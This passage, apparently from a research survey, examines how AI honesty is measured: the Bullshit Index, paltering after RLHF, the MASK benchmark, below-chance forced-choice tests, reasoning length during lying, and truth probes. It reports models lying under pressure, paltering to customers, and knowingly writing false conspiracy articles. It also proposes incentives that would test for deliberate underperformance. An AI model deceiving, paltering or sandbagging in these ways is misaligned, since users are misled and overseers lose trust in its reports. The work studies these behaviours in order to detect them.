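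Testing more products helps only up to a point. If half of them have the feature and beliefs take two values, as here, the largest possible correlation for someone who says yes at least half the time is √((1 − q) / q), where q is the share of positive claims. At 90% positive claims this is .33, so even a concealer who denies the feature only when he believes it is absent can't score below .67. An indifferent speaker with the same share of positive claims would score close to 1 over a large number of products, so the score would still distinguish the two. At 99%, the concealer's lowest possible score is .90, and noise could easily hide the difference.

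The same limit affects the shopping result. Across the three versions of the list, Llama-3-8b's positive claims rose from 40% to 83%. If its beliefs were split evenly, as in the example, this alone would raise the lowest possible index from .18 to .55. The calculation is rough, because the original scenarios have a different mix of facts and the model's beliefs did not fit the example exactly. But this increase of .37 is larger than the .285 that Liang and colleagues found, so their result could come entirely from a model that makes positive claims more often but still bases its denials on its beliefs.

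The index therefore measures how far explicit claims depend on belief, not the motive behind them. A selective liar's claims do depend less on belief than an honest speaker's. Researchers who use the index should at least report the share of positive claims and the average beliefs behind claims and denials, since these cannot be recovered from the single score.

### Why two chatbots scored close to 1

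Liang and colleagues also created BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios for 100 chatbot roles, such as car salesperson and financial adviser. Each role has six customer questions, each posed under four conditions: the background information mentions the product's strengths, mentions its weaknesses, leaves out key details, or is missing. GPT-4o-mini scored .952 on the Bullshit Index and GPT-4o scored .987, which Liang and colleagues take as evidence of "substantial truth-indifference".

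These scores are much weaker evidence than they look, because the analysis used only scenarios with negative facts. For example, the chatbot's instructions might mention that a fund is risky and its strategies are opaque. The researchers then asked the model whether it believed this. Given these instructions, a model should nearly always answer yes, so its beliefs would hardly vary between scenarios.

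When one of two measures hardly varies, the correlation between them will usually be low. Suppose that claims and beliefs correlate at .8 when the standard deviation of the beliefs is .4, as it was for the ten products. If the standard deviation shrinks to .04, the usual formula for a restricted range puts the correlation at about .13. The index rises from .20 to .87, although the model uses its beliefs exactly as before. (The formula assumes a straight-line relationship, so it is only a rough guide when claims are yes or no.)

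Liang and colleagues observe that an ideal model would disclose the negative fact every time. But the index couldn't score that model, because all its claims would be coded 1.

Another problem is that the coding of claims treats leaving out the negative fact the same as denying it, because the judge decides whether the chatbot "explicitly" disclosed the fact. A car salesperson who is asked for an overview and forgets to mention an engine fault would get the same code as one who swears that the engine is perfect.

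The published table also contains an error. It lists a correlation of −.48 and an index of .952 for GPT-4o-mini, but one minus .48 is .52. All six pairs in the table have the same problem, and they would be consistent if the correlations were ten times smaller. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point, with −.048 as the true value, because the text describes the scores as close to the maximum. If the printed correlations are right, then in most conditions both models' claims depend on their beliefs much more than the paper reports. No corrected version or independent replication of the index appears to have been published by December 2026.

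The prompting experiments are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Liang and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step before answering, another language model judged that its answers contained more empty rhetoric (up 20.9 percentage points) and more misleading use of true statements (up 11.5 points). Asking models to serve both a customer and an institution with competing interests increased unverified claims by about 26 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither kind of prompt changed the index much for the two GPT models. Liang and colleagues suggest that prompting may affect rhetoric without affecting indifference, but they acknowledge that scores so close to 1 had little room to rise.

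### Misleading people with true statements

The index covers only explicit claims. In one BullshitEval scenario, a chatbot has to sell a used car whose engine misfires. It mentions the misfires but adds that they "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars". A judge asked only whether the chatbot disclosed the problem would have to say yes, so the index would not capture how the chatbot played it down.

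To study such wording, Liang and colleagues had a language model check answers for four rhetorical forms: empty rhetoric (fluent language that adds nothing), weasel words (vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement), unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence), and paltering (misleading with true statements). The table gives examples of each form, its estimated effect on how well customers chose, and the agreement among human raters.

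| Form | Example | Effect before RLHF | Effect after RLHF | Agreement (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | A car that combines "style, charm, and adventure" | .11 | .08 | .18 |
| Weasel words | A product that "may help improve results in some cases" | −.15 | .04 | .03 |
| Paltering | Praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its high risks | −.49 | −.89 | .11 |
| Unverified claims | Promising faster deliveries without any evidence | −.58 | −.53 | .18 |

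All four forms became more common in the shopping scenarios after RLHF. Paltering increased most, by 57.8%, and unverified claims increased by 55.6%. These figures appear to be percentage points. On BullshitEval, the increases were only about 8 to 10 points.

In one conversation, a customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three models listed had one, and the list did not give the filter type for the third, which was the cheapest. Before training, the chatbot named the two suitable models and recommended the cheaper one. After training, it recommended the third as the cheapest option that "may meet your requirement", and praised it for being bagless and having a cord. It did not mention that the filter type was missing.

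Liang and colleagues estimated the harm with a regression on the value of the products people chose after talking to the chatbot. Each estimate is the expected change in that value when one form is present and the other three stay the same. Paltering became nearly twice as harmful after training, and more harmful than unverified claims. However, the regression included only the four forms, not the facts of the scenario. A chatbot has more reason to palter when the cheapest product lacks the feature, and the customer is also more likely to choose badly then, so some of the estimated harm may come from the scenario.

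The labels are also unreliable. In a study with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each combination of form and conversation, across 30 conversations. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from .03 to .18. Low agreement on paltering is unsurprising, because participants saw only the customer's question and the chatbot's answer and so couldn't know which facts the chatbot had left out.

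The language model that labelled the conversations agreed with the human majority on 70% to 90% of them, depending on the form of bullshit. It agreed on every case where at least 80% of the participants had given the same answer, but those were the easy cases. In a follow-up study, 300 people who saw the model's reasoning mostly accepted its labels, though Liang and colleagues recognise that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

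Weasel words are a particular problem because the judge's instructions list "might" and "could" among the warning signs, and an honest speaker who is unsure would use the same words. In political conversations, weasel words were the most common of the four forms in all five models tested. They appeared in 91% of GPT-4o-mini's answers to one set of questions about conspiracy theories, but some of those answers may have been suitably cautious rather than evasive.

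One way to avoid such judgements about a single answer is to compare two answers based on the same facts. In each of 160 scenarios in *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 models three facts in favour of a decision and three against it, and asked for a short summary to help someone decide. In one condition the summary had no further purpose. In the other, the model worked for an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more people taking up a financial product.

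Even with a goal, the models included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. But they put favourable facts first more often, by about 11 percentage points, and described the facts in ways that suited the goal. Each mention of a fact scored 1 if its framing favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it went against the goal, and the average rose by .20. For example, describing a maximum cost of $8,900 as "just $8,900" makes it sound smaller without changing the number.

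This is good evidence that a goal can change the slant of a summary without changing its facts. It doesn't show what the models believed or whether they tried to mislead anyone, and Giannouris and colleagues deliberately don't infer either. A model that slants its summary at least uses the facts, since it has to work out which ones help the institution. It seems more like the politician who chooses her true statements carefully than the orator who doesn't care about history.

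*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) separates omission from "pragmatic distortion", such as quoting a real source out of context, whereas Liang and colleagues count both as paltering. The distinction matters because scorers can catch omissions with a checklist of facts, but not pragmatic distortions. In *DECOR* (2026), judges check each piece of information in an answer for manipulation instead of labelling the whole answer.

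### Alternatives to the correlation

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what the listener ends up believing. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, they had models talk to each other in roles such as house seller and buyer. After each message, another model estimated the buyer's beliefs about the house, and they calculated how far these were from the truth. This measure, called belief misalignment, matched human judgements of deception better than the existing measures they tested. It can capture the effect of a true but misleading statement, but a seller who was sincerely wrong about the house would also score badly.

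Abdulhai and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF were deceptive at an average rate of 43%. They did not compare the same models before and after training, so their finding doesn't confirm the shopping result.

In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) score each answer separately, which avoids the problem of sellers who never say no. They ask the model how likely its answer is to be correct (b) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (c), then subtract b from c. In their main tests of deception that nobody had asked for, the average difference was positive for deceptive answers (.03 to .31) and negative for non-deceptive ones (−.17 to −.001) across both models and both sets of questions.

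A positive difference means that a model finds a claim easier to defend than to believe. This could be true of both a concealer and an indifferent speaker, so the score doesn't distinguish them. Asad and colleagues also note that the beliefs are the model's own reports and haven't been verified. Other researchers had trained two models to answer falsely when a prompt contained a woman's name. These models reported average beliefs of .84 and .87 in their false answers. The training had changed either what the models took to be true or what they reported, and the score can't show which.

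*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the probability that a model answers incorrectly when it has a reason to lie. The measure covers only questions that the model can answer correctly, which helps to rule out ignorance. On yes-or-no questions, it would also separate models that lie consistently, which score close to 1, from models that answer at random, which score about .5. With the Bullshit Index, telling liars from honest speakers requires the sign of r.

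*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks what the model knows in each case. Before a customer-service conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. They score the conversation for lying only if the model answers correctly. The measure is a rate of false claims, so it doesn't require the model's beliefs to vary and works even if every customer is entitled to a refund. Most of the false claims it finds are good candidates for knowing falsehoods, but a model could make them either to hide the refund or because it had stopped taking the policy into account.

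The same researchers trained models on their customer-service cases, and no reward that favoured the company increased lying by more than chance. These results don't contradict the shopping experiment, because the training runs were small and the shopping experiment used different models and rewarded customer satisfaction. But they suggest that the jump from 11.8% to 67.9% depends on the details of the training and may not occur in every model trained with RLHF.

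## Changing the incentive and watching the answers

The customer-service study described above asked models about a policy twice, once neutrally and once in a conversation where a false answer would suit the company. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a much wider range of topics. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has 1,500 cases in which a model has some reason to say something false.

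### How MASK identifies a lie

Each case concerns a proposition that researchers can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Researchers first find out what the model believes. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, gives the example "Can living woolly mammoths be found in the San Diego Zoo?" The model answers this question three times without pressure toward either answer. If the three answers agree, it answers two related questions. If those answers are consistent with the original one, the original counts as the model's belief.

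In the second step, the model gets a prompt that pressures it. Some prompts give it private facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Others instruct it to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, defend a false statement it made earlier, invent statistics or write disinformation. People wrote these prompts by hand because automatically generated ones were poor and repetitive.

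In the third step, another language model reads the answers and records which version of the proposition each one supports, and a program compares the results. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief and as honest if it matches. The judging model is strict, so an answer like "some people say" does not count as taking a side. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic procedure's in 86.4% of them.

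Cases in which the model evades the question or has no stable belief count as neither honest nor lies. This is sensible, since a model can't contradict a belief it doesn't have. But the published honesty score is the percentage of cases that are not lies, so these cases raise it. The table uses Ren and colleagues' results for five models. The last column, calculated from their figures, leaves out the cases that were neither honest nor lies.

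| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4 | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 72.0 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5 | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 37.0 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9 | 49% |

Llama 3.2 1B has the highest honesty score of any model in the paper, although its beliefs were correct in only 23% of cases. When it did take a clear position on something it had a belief about, it contradicted that belief about half the time. A model that ignored its beliefs and answered yes-or-no propositions at random would do the same.

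Ren and colleagues were aware of this problem. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of .87) but lower honesty scores (−.60). When they left out cases where a model had no belief, the correlation with honesty was weaker but still negative. Having more beliefs to contradict therefore doesn't fully explain why these models lied more.

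The score also misses subtler ways that people mislead. In a LessWrong forum post, also called *The MASK Benchmark*, the developers acknowledge that they count lies of omission as evasion, even though such lies can manipulate what a user believes. Carson's politician, who said true but irrelevant things about the Supreme Court, would get a perfect honesty score.

### What a MASK lie shows about the model

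A lie on MASK is good evidence that the model knowingly said something false, which fits both profile (b), concealment, and profile (c), indifference. The benchmark can't separate the two because its prompts always push towards a falsehood. A model that says whatever the prompt favours, without using its beliefs, would lie in every case. To detect such a model, researchers would need matching prompts that push just as hard towards something it believes. The model would follow the pressure in both cases, just as Louise, the umbrella seller, would have talked about rain either way.

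Ren and colleagues tried to confirm their results by asking GPT-4o afterwards, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies. This supports the labels, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o took the truth into account when it made the statement, because it could have assessed whether the statement was true only when asked.

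Honesty scores on the October 2026 leaderboard, which uses 500 private cases, ranged from 42.4 to 96.3. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3, while the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 44.5. Scale Labs notes that about 25% to 35% of responses were evasive or lacked a belief, so a score above 90 does not mean that a model stated its beliefs in 90% of cases.

Newer models are not always more honest. On the public cases, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's safety reports. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a lower honesty rate for that model than for the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. The new model was more likely to write conspiracy theories when instructed to, such as that the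 moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids.

In these cases Mythos 5.1 wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, then went along with it, partly because it considered the request "low-harm". This is more informative than the score, because it shows that the model had not mistaken the claim for a fact. But it would presumably have written much the same article if it had believed that the landing was faked, which is closer to Louise than to a liar who chooses words to fit the facts. It is also unclear whether anyone was deceived, since a person who asks for an article about a faked moon landing may know perfectly well that it is false. (Deciding what counts as deception is a general difficulty for tests of this kind.)

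### Whether a neutral answer is a belief

This method depends on the neutral answers being stable enough to count as beliefs. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading material to the prompt reduced the model's accuracy on them to 33.8%. For example, it always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other AI agents in the conversation favoured Jacob Palis.

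The drop was much smaller in their main tests, which used 2,000 questions and four models. Xu and colleagues suspected that an answer is more robust if the model also knows related facts, so they wrote about eight related questions for each original one. They then calculated a score:

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the corresponding rates for the m related questions. Suppose a model always gets the original question and two related questions right, and gets two other related questions right half the time. Its score is 1 × (1 × 1 × .5 × .5)^(1/4), or .71. A model that got the original question right but almost always got the related ones wrong would score close to 0.

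For each model, Xu and colleagues took the questions it had always answered correctly, ranked them by this score, and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%. They then showed the models a conversation in which other agents gave a wrong answer or discussed a wrong candidate.

| Fall in accuracy after misleading conversation | Bottom 35% | Top 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
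| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

This supports MASK's use of related questions, because the models were less likely to abandon answers that fit with other answers. But they still abandoned more than a tenth of the best-supported answers, and MASK checks only two related questions instead of eight.

It is less clear that the models changed their beliefs. The experiment resembles Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. Some of them knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out. A model that repeats other agents' wrong answer might likewise be going along with them without believing it.

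In one of Xu and colleagues' conditions, the agents never answered the question and only mentioned true facts about the wrong candidate. Accuracy on the weakly supported questions fell sharply here too. There was no wrong answer to agree with, so going along with the group is a less likely explanation, and the answers to these questions were probably fragile. However, asking Qwen3 to reconsider its answer reduced the fall in accuracy on weakly supported questions from 28.8% to 16.0%, so the model still had the right answer available for many of the questions it got wrong.

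A prompt meant to give a model a reason to lie could therefore change what the model takes to be true. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by excluding prompts that present new evidence, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that mentioning a rival answer can be enough to cause it. Asking the neutral question again after the pressured one would be safer. If the model returns to its first answer, the pressure probably changed only what it said.

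Answers to the same pressured prompt also vary between runs. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressured prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63.0% of cases, compared with 44.5% in a single run. A single honest answer is therefore weak evidence that a model would be honest the next time.

### Scoring worse than chance

Psychologists face a related problem when they try to detect people who are faking memory loss. Suppose a man accused of robbery says he remembers nothing. An examiner asks him a series of questions about the robbery, each with several answers that would seem equally likely to someone who wasn't there, and insists that he choose one. If he has really forgotten, he can only guess, and he should get about as many right as chance predicts. If he remembers and avoids the right answers, he will do worse than chance, because he has to know the right answers to avoid them.

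With 40 questions and four options each, a guesser gets 10 right on average. The probability of getting exactly k right is

P(k) = C(40, k) × .25^k × .75^(40 − k)

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 40. Adding up the probabilities for zero, one, two and three right answers gives .00001 + .00013 + .00087 + .00368, or about .0047. A guesser would therefore get three or fewer right only about 0.5% of the time. Four or fewer has a probability of 1.6%, and five or fewer has a probability of 4.3%.

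A language model needs a neutral round first, because a model that has learned a popular misconception could score below chance without hiding anything. The table shows one way to interpret the two rounds together.

| Right answers out of 40, neutral | Right answers with a reason to mislead | Profiles that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 38 | Sincere (a) |
| 38 | 2 | Tracks the truth and conceals it (b) |
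| 38 | 10 | Tracks the truth but does not use it (c), or conceals it by imitating a guesser (b) |
| 10 | 10 | Holds no record (d), or conceals it in both rounds (b) |
| 2 | 2 | Sincere but wrong (a) |

The second row is the most valuable because it gives stronger evidence than any of the previous measures could that a model's false answers depend on what it knows. But the inference works only if the incentive doesn't point to a particular wrong answer. If the prompt includes the answer the user hopes for, and that answer is always wrong, a model that always picks it will get none right without considering which answer is true. Many of MASK's prompts have this weakness, such as the drafts that already contain the falsehood. A better incentive would reward wrong answers in general. For example, researchers could tell the model that a high score will lead its developers to restrict it.

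The wrong options must also be as attractive as the right one to someone who doesn't know the answer. If the right answers tend to be dull, a speaker who always picks the most striking option will score below chance too. An examiner can check this by giving the questions to people who know nothing about the robbery. With models, researchers could show another model the options without the question and see whether it picks the right ones less often than chance.

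A score at chance is much harder to interpret. A model that knows all the answers and is good at concealing them can deliberately get 10 of the 40 right. Even six right answers would be enough to avoid suspicion, because a guesser gets six or fewer nearly 10% of the time. A fall from 38 in the neutral round to 10 rules out simple ignorance, but it doesn't show whether the model is concealing the truth or ignoring it.

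An indifferent speaker doesn't have to answer at random either. Frankfurt's orator says what sounds patriotic, and some of it is true. A model that picks the most familiar option would often be right, because true statements tend to be repeated more often than any particular false one. It could score well above chance and look sincere. Forced choice can therefore show that a model avoids the truth, but not that it is indifferent to it.

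By the same reasoning, *Can LLMs Lie?* has a weakness. Its lying score counts any wrong answer as a lie, so a model guessing at random on four-option questions would score .75. With 40 questions, a model would need 37 wrong answers, a score of .925, before guessing became as unlikely an explanation as in the example above.

The problem is worse for open questions, where almost any invented answer is wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to lie about who Jeff Bezos is, it described him as a line cook from New Orleans. A model with no information about Bezos could have written the same thing. Some experiments used a graded score that gave a convincing lie 9 points and gibberish 3, so a model that produced only gibberish would still score a third as much as one that lied convincingly.

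A model told to lie could invent an answer without regard to the truth, even on questions it can answer. Multiple-choice questions would be a better test, such as asking whether the capital of Australia is Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne or Perth. If the model avoided the correct answer on almost every such question, it would have to be using information about which answers were correct, provided that the other options were just as tempting.

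### Reasoning length as a counterpart to response time

Researchers also study lying in people by timing their answers. *Lying takes time*, a 2017 meta-analysis of response-time studies by Suchotzki and colleagues, supports the view that lying takes longer than telling the truth. The usual explanation is that a liar has to recall the truth, hold it back and choose something else to say, while an honest person only has to recall it.

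Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens (words or parts of words) in that reasoning is a rough counterpart to a person's thinking time. De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that models tended to use more reasoning tokens on problems that took people longer.

In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (October 2026), Morales, Dominik and colleagues used this measure to compare truth-telling, lying and bullshitting. They wrote 210 four-option multiple-choice questions. Some asked the model to apply a rule to a case, some asked about facts, such as how most people define fraud, and some asked what a person ought to do. For each question, they told the model to play a truth-teller, a liar who always says what is false, or a bullshitter who speaks "without regard for whether it is actually true or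 false". The model had to think carefully step by step, then answer with a single letter.

Morales and colleagues tested Gemma-4-e4b, Qwen-3.5-9b and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model answered every question in all three roles 11 to 20 times, with no memory of earlier questions. The models played the first two roles well. As truth-tellers they were right at least 99.9% of the time, and as liars they were wrong at least 96% of the time. Morales and colleagues left out the few answers that didn't fit these roles.

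They predicted that lying would take the most reasoning and bullshitting the least, since a bullshitter doesn't need to work out what is true. Lying did take more reasoning than truth-telling, but bullshitting also took more than truth-telling in all three models.

| | Gemma | GPT-OSS | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning as truth-teller, compared with liar | 10.3% less | 50.9% less | 68.0% less |
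| Reasoning as truth-teller, compared with bullshitter | 9.4% less | 51.8% less | 75.3% less |
| Reasoning as bullshitter, compared with liar | 0.9% less (not significant) | 1.7% more (not significant) | 29.4% more |
| Right answers as bullshitter | 11.9% | 76.1% | 41.2% |

These are large effects in two of the models. GPT-OSS used about twice as many tokens to bullshit as to tell the truth, and Qwen used about four times as many. The role accounted for 42% of the relevant variation in reasoning length in Gemma, 90% in GPT-OSS and 97% in Qwen. (These figures are partial eta-squared, which leaves out variation that the analysis attributes to other sources, such as differences between questions.)

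The figures for Gemma understate the difference because they exclude answers without reasoning. Gemma skipped reasoning on 28.4% of questions as a truth-teller, but on only 5.8% as a liar and 8.2% as a bullshitter.

Whether the models reasoned longer when lying or when bullshitting depended on the type of question. On questions about applying a rule, Gemma reasoned 16.6% longer as a liar than as a bullshitter. On questions of fact and questions about what someone ought to do, it reasoned between 6% and 7% longer as a bullshitter. On questions of fact, it reasoned no longer when lying than when telling the truth. GPT-OSS reasoned 18.5% longer as a bullshitter than as a liar on questions about what someone ought to do, but not on the other types.

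### Why playing a bullshitter takes effort

The bottom row of the table suggests why the prediction failed. If the models had picked options at random, they would have been right about 25% of the time, but none was close to that. Gemma did much worse than chance, as if it had avoided the right answer on about half the questions and guessed on the rest. GPT-OSS did much better than chance, as if it had given the right answer on about two-thirds of the questions and guessed on the rest.

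Neither model's answers look like indifference. By the forced-choice reasoning, Gemma probably identified the right answers and avoided them, although it might have preferred outrageous options that happened to be wrong. GPT-OSS mostly just answered the questions. The models seem to have interpreted the same instruction differently, with Gemma's bullshitter behaving more like a liar and GPT-OSS's more like a truth-teller.

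Someone who doesn't care about the truth can say the first thing that comes to mind. An actor playing such a person has to decide what that person would say, and one obvious way is to work out the right answer first and then decide whether to give it. Always giving the right answer wouldn't look indifferent, and never giving it would look like lying, so the actor has to keep track of the right answer to seem indifferent to it. Qwen ran into this difficulty when it wrote in its reasoning, "If I am a bullshitter, do I answer correctly?"

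Morales and colleagues also point out that their instructions conflicted. They asked the model to think carefully about each question but not to care about the answer, and GPT-OSS sometimes spent part of its reasoning on this contradiction. Developers also train models to be honest, so both the liar and bullshitter roles required a departure from their usual behaviour. Qwen's reasoning sometimes considered whether the role was a test of its safety training.

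These explanations also apply to lying, which makes the main result harder to interpret. Some of the models' reasoning does look like human lying. GPT-OSS identified the correct answer, ruled it out and chose among the other three. But the liar's role was also more complicated than the truth-teller's, and the models sometimes used tokens to check that they had understood it. Morales and colleagues quote examples of both kinds of reasoning but didn't count how often each occurred.

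One possible control would be a role that is complicated but honest. For example, researchers could tell the model to find the right answer and then give the next letter of the alphabet, in a code the reader knows. The model would have to hold back the right letter and produce another, but it wouldn't be deceiving anyone. If this took as many tokens as lying, the extra reasoning in lying would reflect the added step rather than anything specific to dishonesty.

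Even without such a control, reasoning length could be useful in practice. OpenAI, for instance, doesn't show developers its models' raw reasoning but does report how many tokens it contained. Response time could substitute where no count is available. It correlated almost perfectly with the number of tokens for the two models that Morales and colleagues ran on their own computers, and at .78 for GPT-OSS, which they used over the internet.

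However, Morales and colleagues compared average reasoning lengths for the same questions in different roles. They didn't test whether the length of a single answer's reasoning can reveal a lie. Long reasoning might mean that the question was hard, and a model could learn to lie with less reasoning. The best evidence that the effect extends beyond role-play comes from another 2026 study, by Taylor and Bergen, which Morales and colleagues cite. It found that four models, including GPT-OSS-120B, reasoned longer when they misrepresented their own actions without any instruction to deceive.

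No comparable evidence exists here for bullshitting. The human studies that Morales and colleagues cite concern lying, and their own results don't count against Frankfurt's account because the models were probably tracking the truth while role-playing indifference to it. A fairer test would give no role-play instructions and would measure reasoning length in a model whose training had made its statements independent of what it represents as true.

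## Whether a model holds an internal record of truth

All the tests so far use a model's answers, or the probabilities of those answers, to estimate what it takes to be true. A truth probe uses the model's internal activity instead.

### How to build a truth probe

Researchers start with statements they can check, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and label each one true or false. They feed the statements to the model without asking it anything. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every token. The researchers pick a layer, usually after trying several, and record its list for one token in each statement, traditionally the last.

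A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. If h is the list of numbers, θ the list of weights and β the constant, then

score = h · θ + β

Training chooses the weights and the constant so that true statements score above zero and false ones below. Suppose a model had only two numbers per statement, with averages of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The simplest method uses the difference between these averages, (2, −1), as the weights. Before adding the constant, the average true statement scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the average false one scores 2 − 2 = 0, so a constant of −2.5 puts the dividing line halfway between them. The probe would classify a new statement with the numbers (2, 0) as true, because it scores 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. Researchers call the list of weights a truth direction, because moving the model's activity in that direction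 raises the score.

The last step is to test the probe on new statements, preferably about a topic it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on cities that also works on medicines can't be relying on something peculiar to cities. The format of the text also matters. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained probes on plain sentences and applied them to sentences in a chat. A randomly chosen true statement outscored a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time for Qwen 3 8B. However, the score separating true from false statements differed between the two formats, so a cutoff chosen on plain sentences can give wrong results in a chat even if the ranking is nearly perfect.

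### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network as a truth probe on labelled statements and reported high accuracy. But their statements included no negations, such as "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements to a set of common facts, and accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This happened even when they gave the probes some training on other negated sentences, as they recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

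A probe could fail this way if it had learned how closely the words in a sentence are associated. It would correctly classify "Beijing is in China" as true, but it would also classify "Beijing is not in China" as true, because both contain the same two closely associated names. If half the statements were negated, it would get only the negated ones wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. *How well do truth probes generalise* describes the hypothesis that what a probe finds depends on the size of the model. Small models may represent only surface features of a sentence, medium-sized ones something like this association, and large ones perhaps truth itself.

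In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. They looked for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores, since exactly one of them is true. Herrmann and Levinstein found this method fragile too, and they think this is because adding "not" also reverses many other properties. For example, if most Westerners believe a statement, they don't believe its negation.

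### Four conditions for calling a reading a belief

These failures led Herrmann and Levinstein to propose four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as a belief. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

The first requirement is accuracy, meaning a probe's readings should mostly be right on questions the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with simple matters such as whether it is raining before moving on to monetary policy. Accuracy isn't enough on its own, because researchers can only label settled claims, and the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

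Coherence requires the readings to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when a sentence's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model's probabilities for the two should add up to 1.

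Uniformity requires the same probe to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked truth about cities in one way and about medicines in another would still be tracking truth, but researchers couldn't use a probe trained on cities to find out what it takes to be true about medicines. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction sometimes differed between plain and negated statements about cities.

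The last condition, use, is that the model relies on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can test this by changing the state and checking whether the output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If researchers push its activity for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that information.

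Use is the condition that matters most for bullshitting, because a model with profile (c) has an accurate record but doesn't use it in what it says. A model that does use its record isn't necessarily honest, though, because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs help a deceiver as much as a truth-teller.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four conditions with linear probes on the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer adds to) and on single attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activity along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found consistent truth directions across subjects, so uniformity may depend on how researchers train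 the probe as well as on the model. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a belief by what it does. One can accept their measurements without accepting this conclusion. Researchers can tell the four profiles apart as long as a record exists and they can read it.

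*No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) also checks its probes against the four conditions. It uses the probes to test whether models internally treat their own statements about being conscious as true. In support of accuracy and use, it reports that the readings stayed stable when the researchers told the models to deceive. This is good evidence that a record can persist when a model is told to lie, but weaker evidence of use, because the reading could also stay the same while the answer changes if the record had no effect on the answer.

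### Statements a model knows nothing about

Most early probes classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no basis for representing it as false. A two-class probe must still label the statement true or false, so a model with profile (d) would appear to represent it as one or the other.

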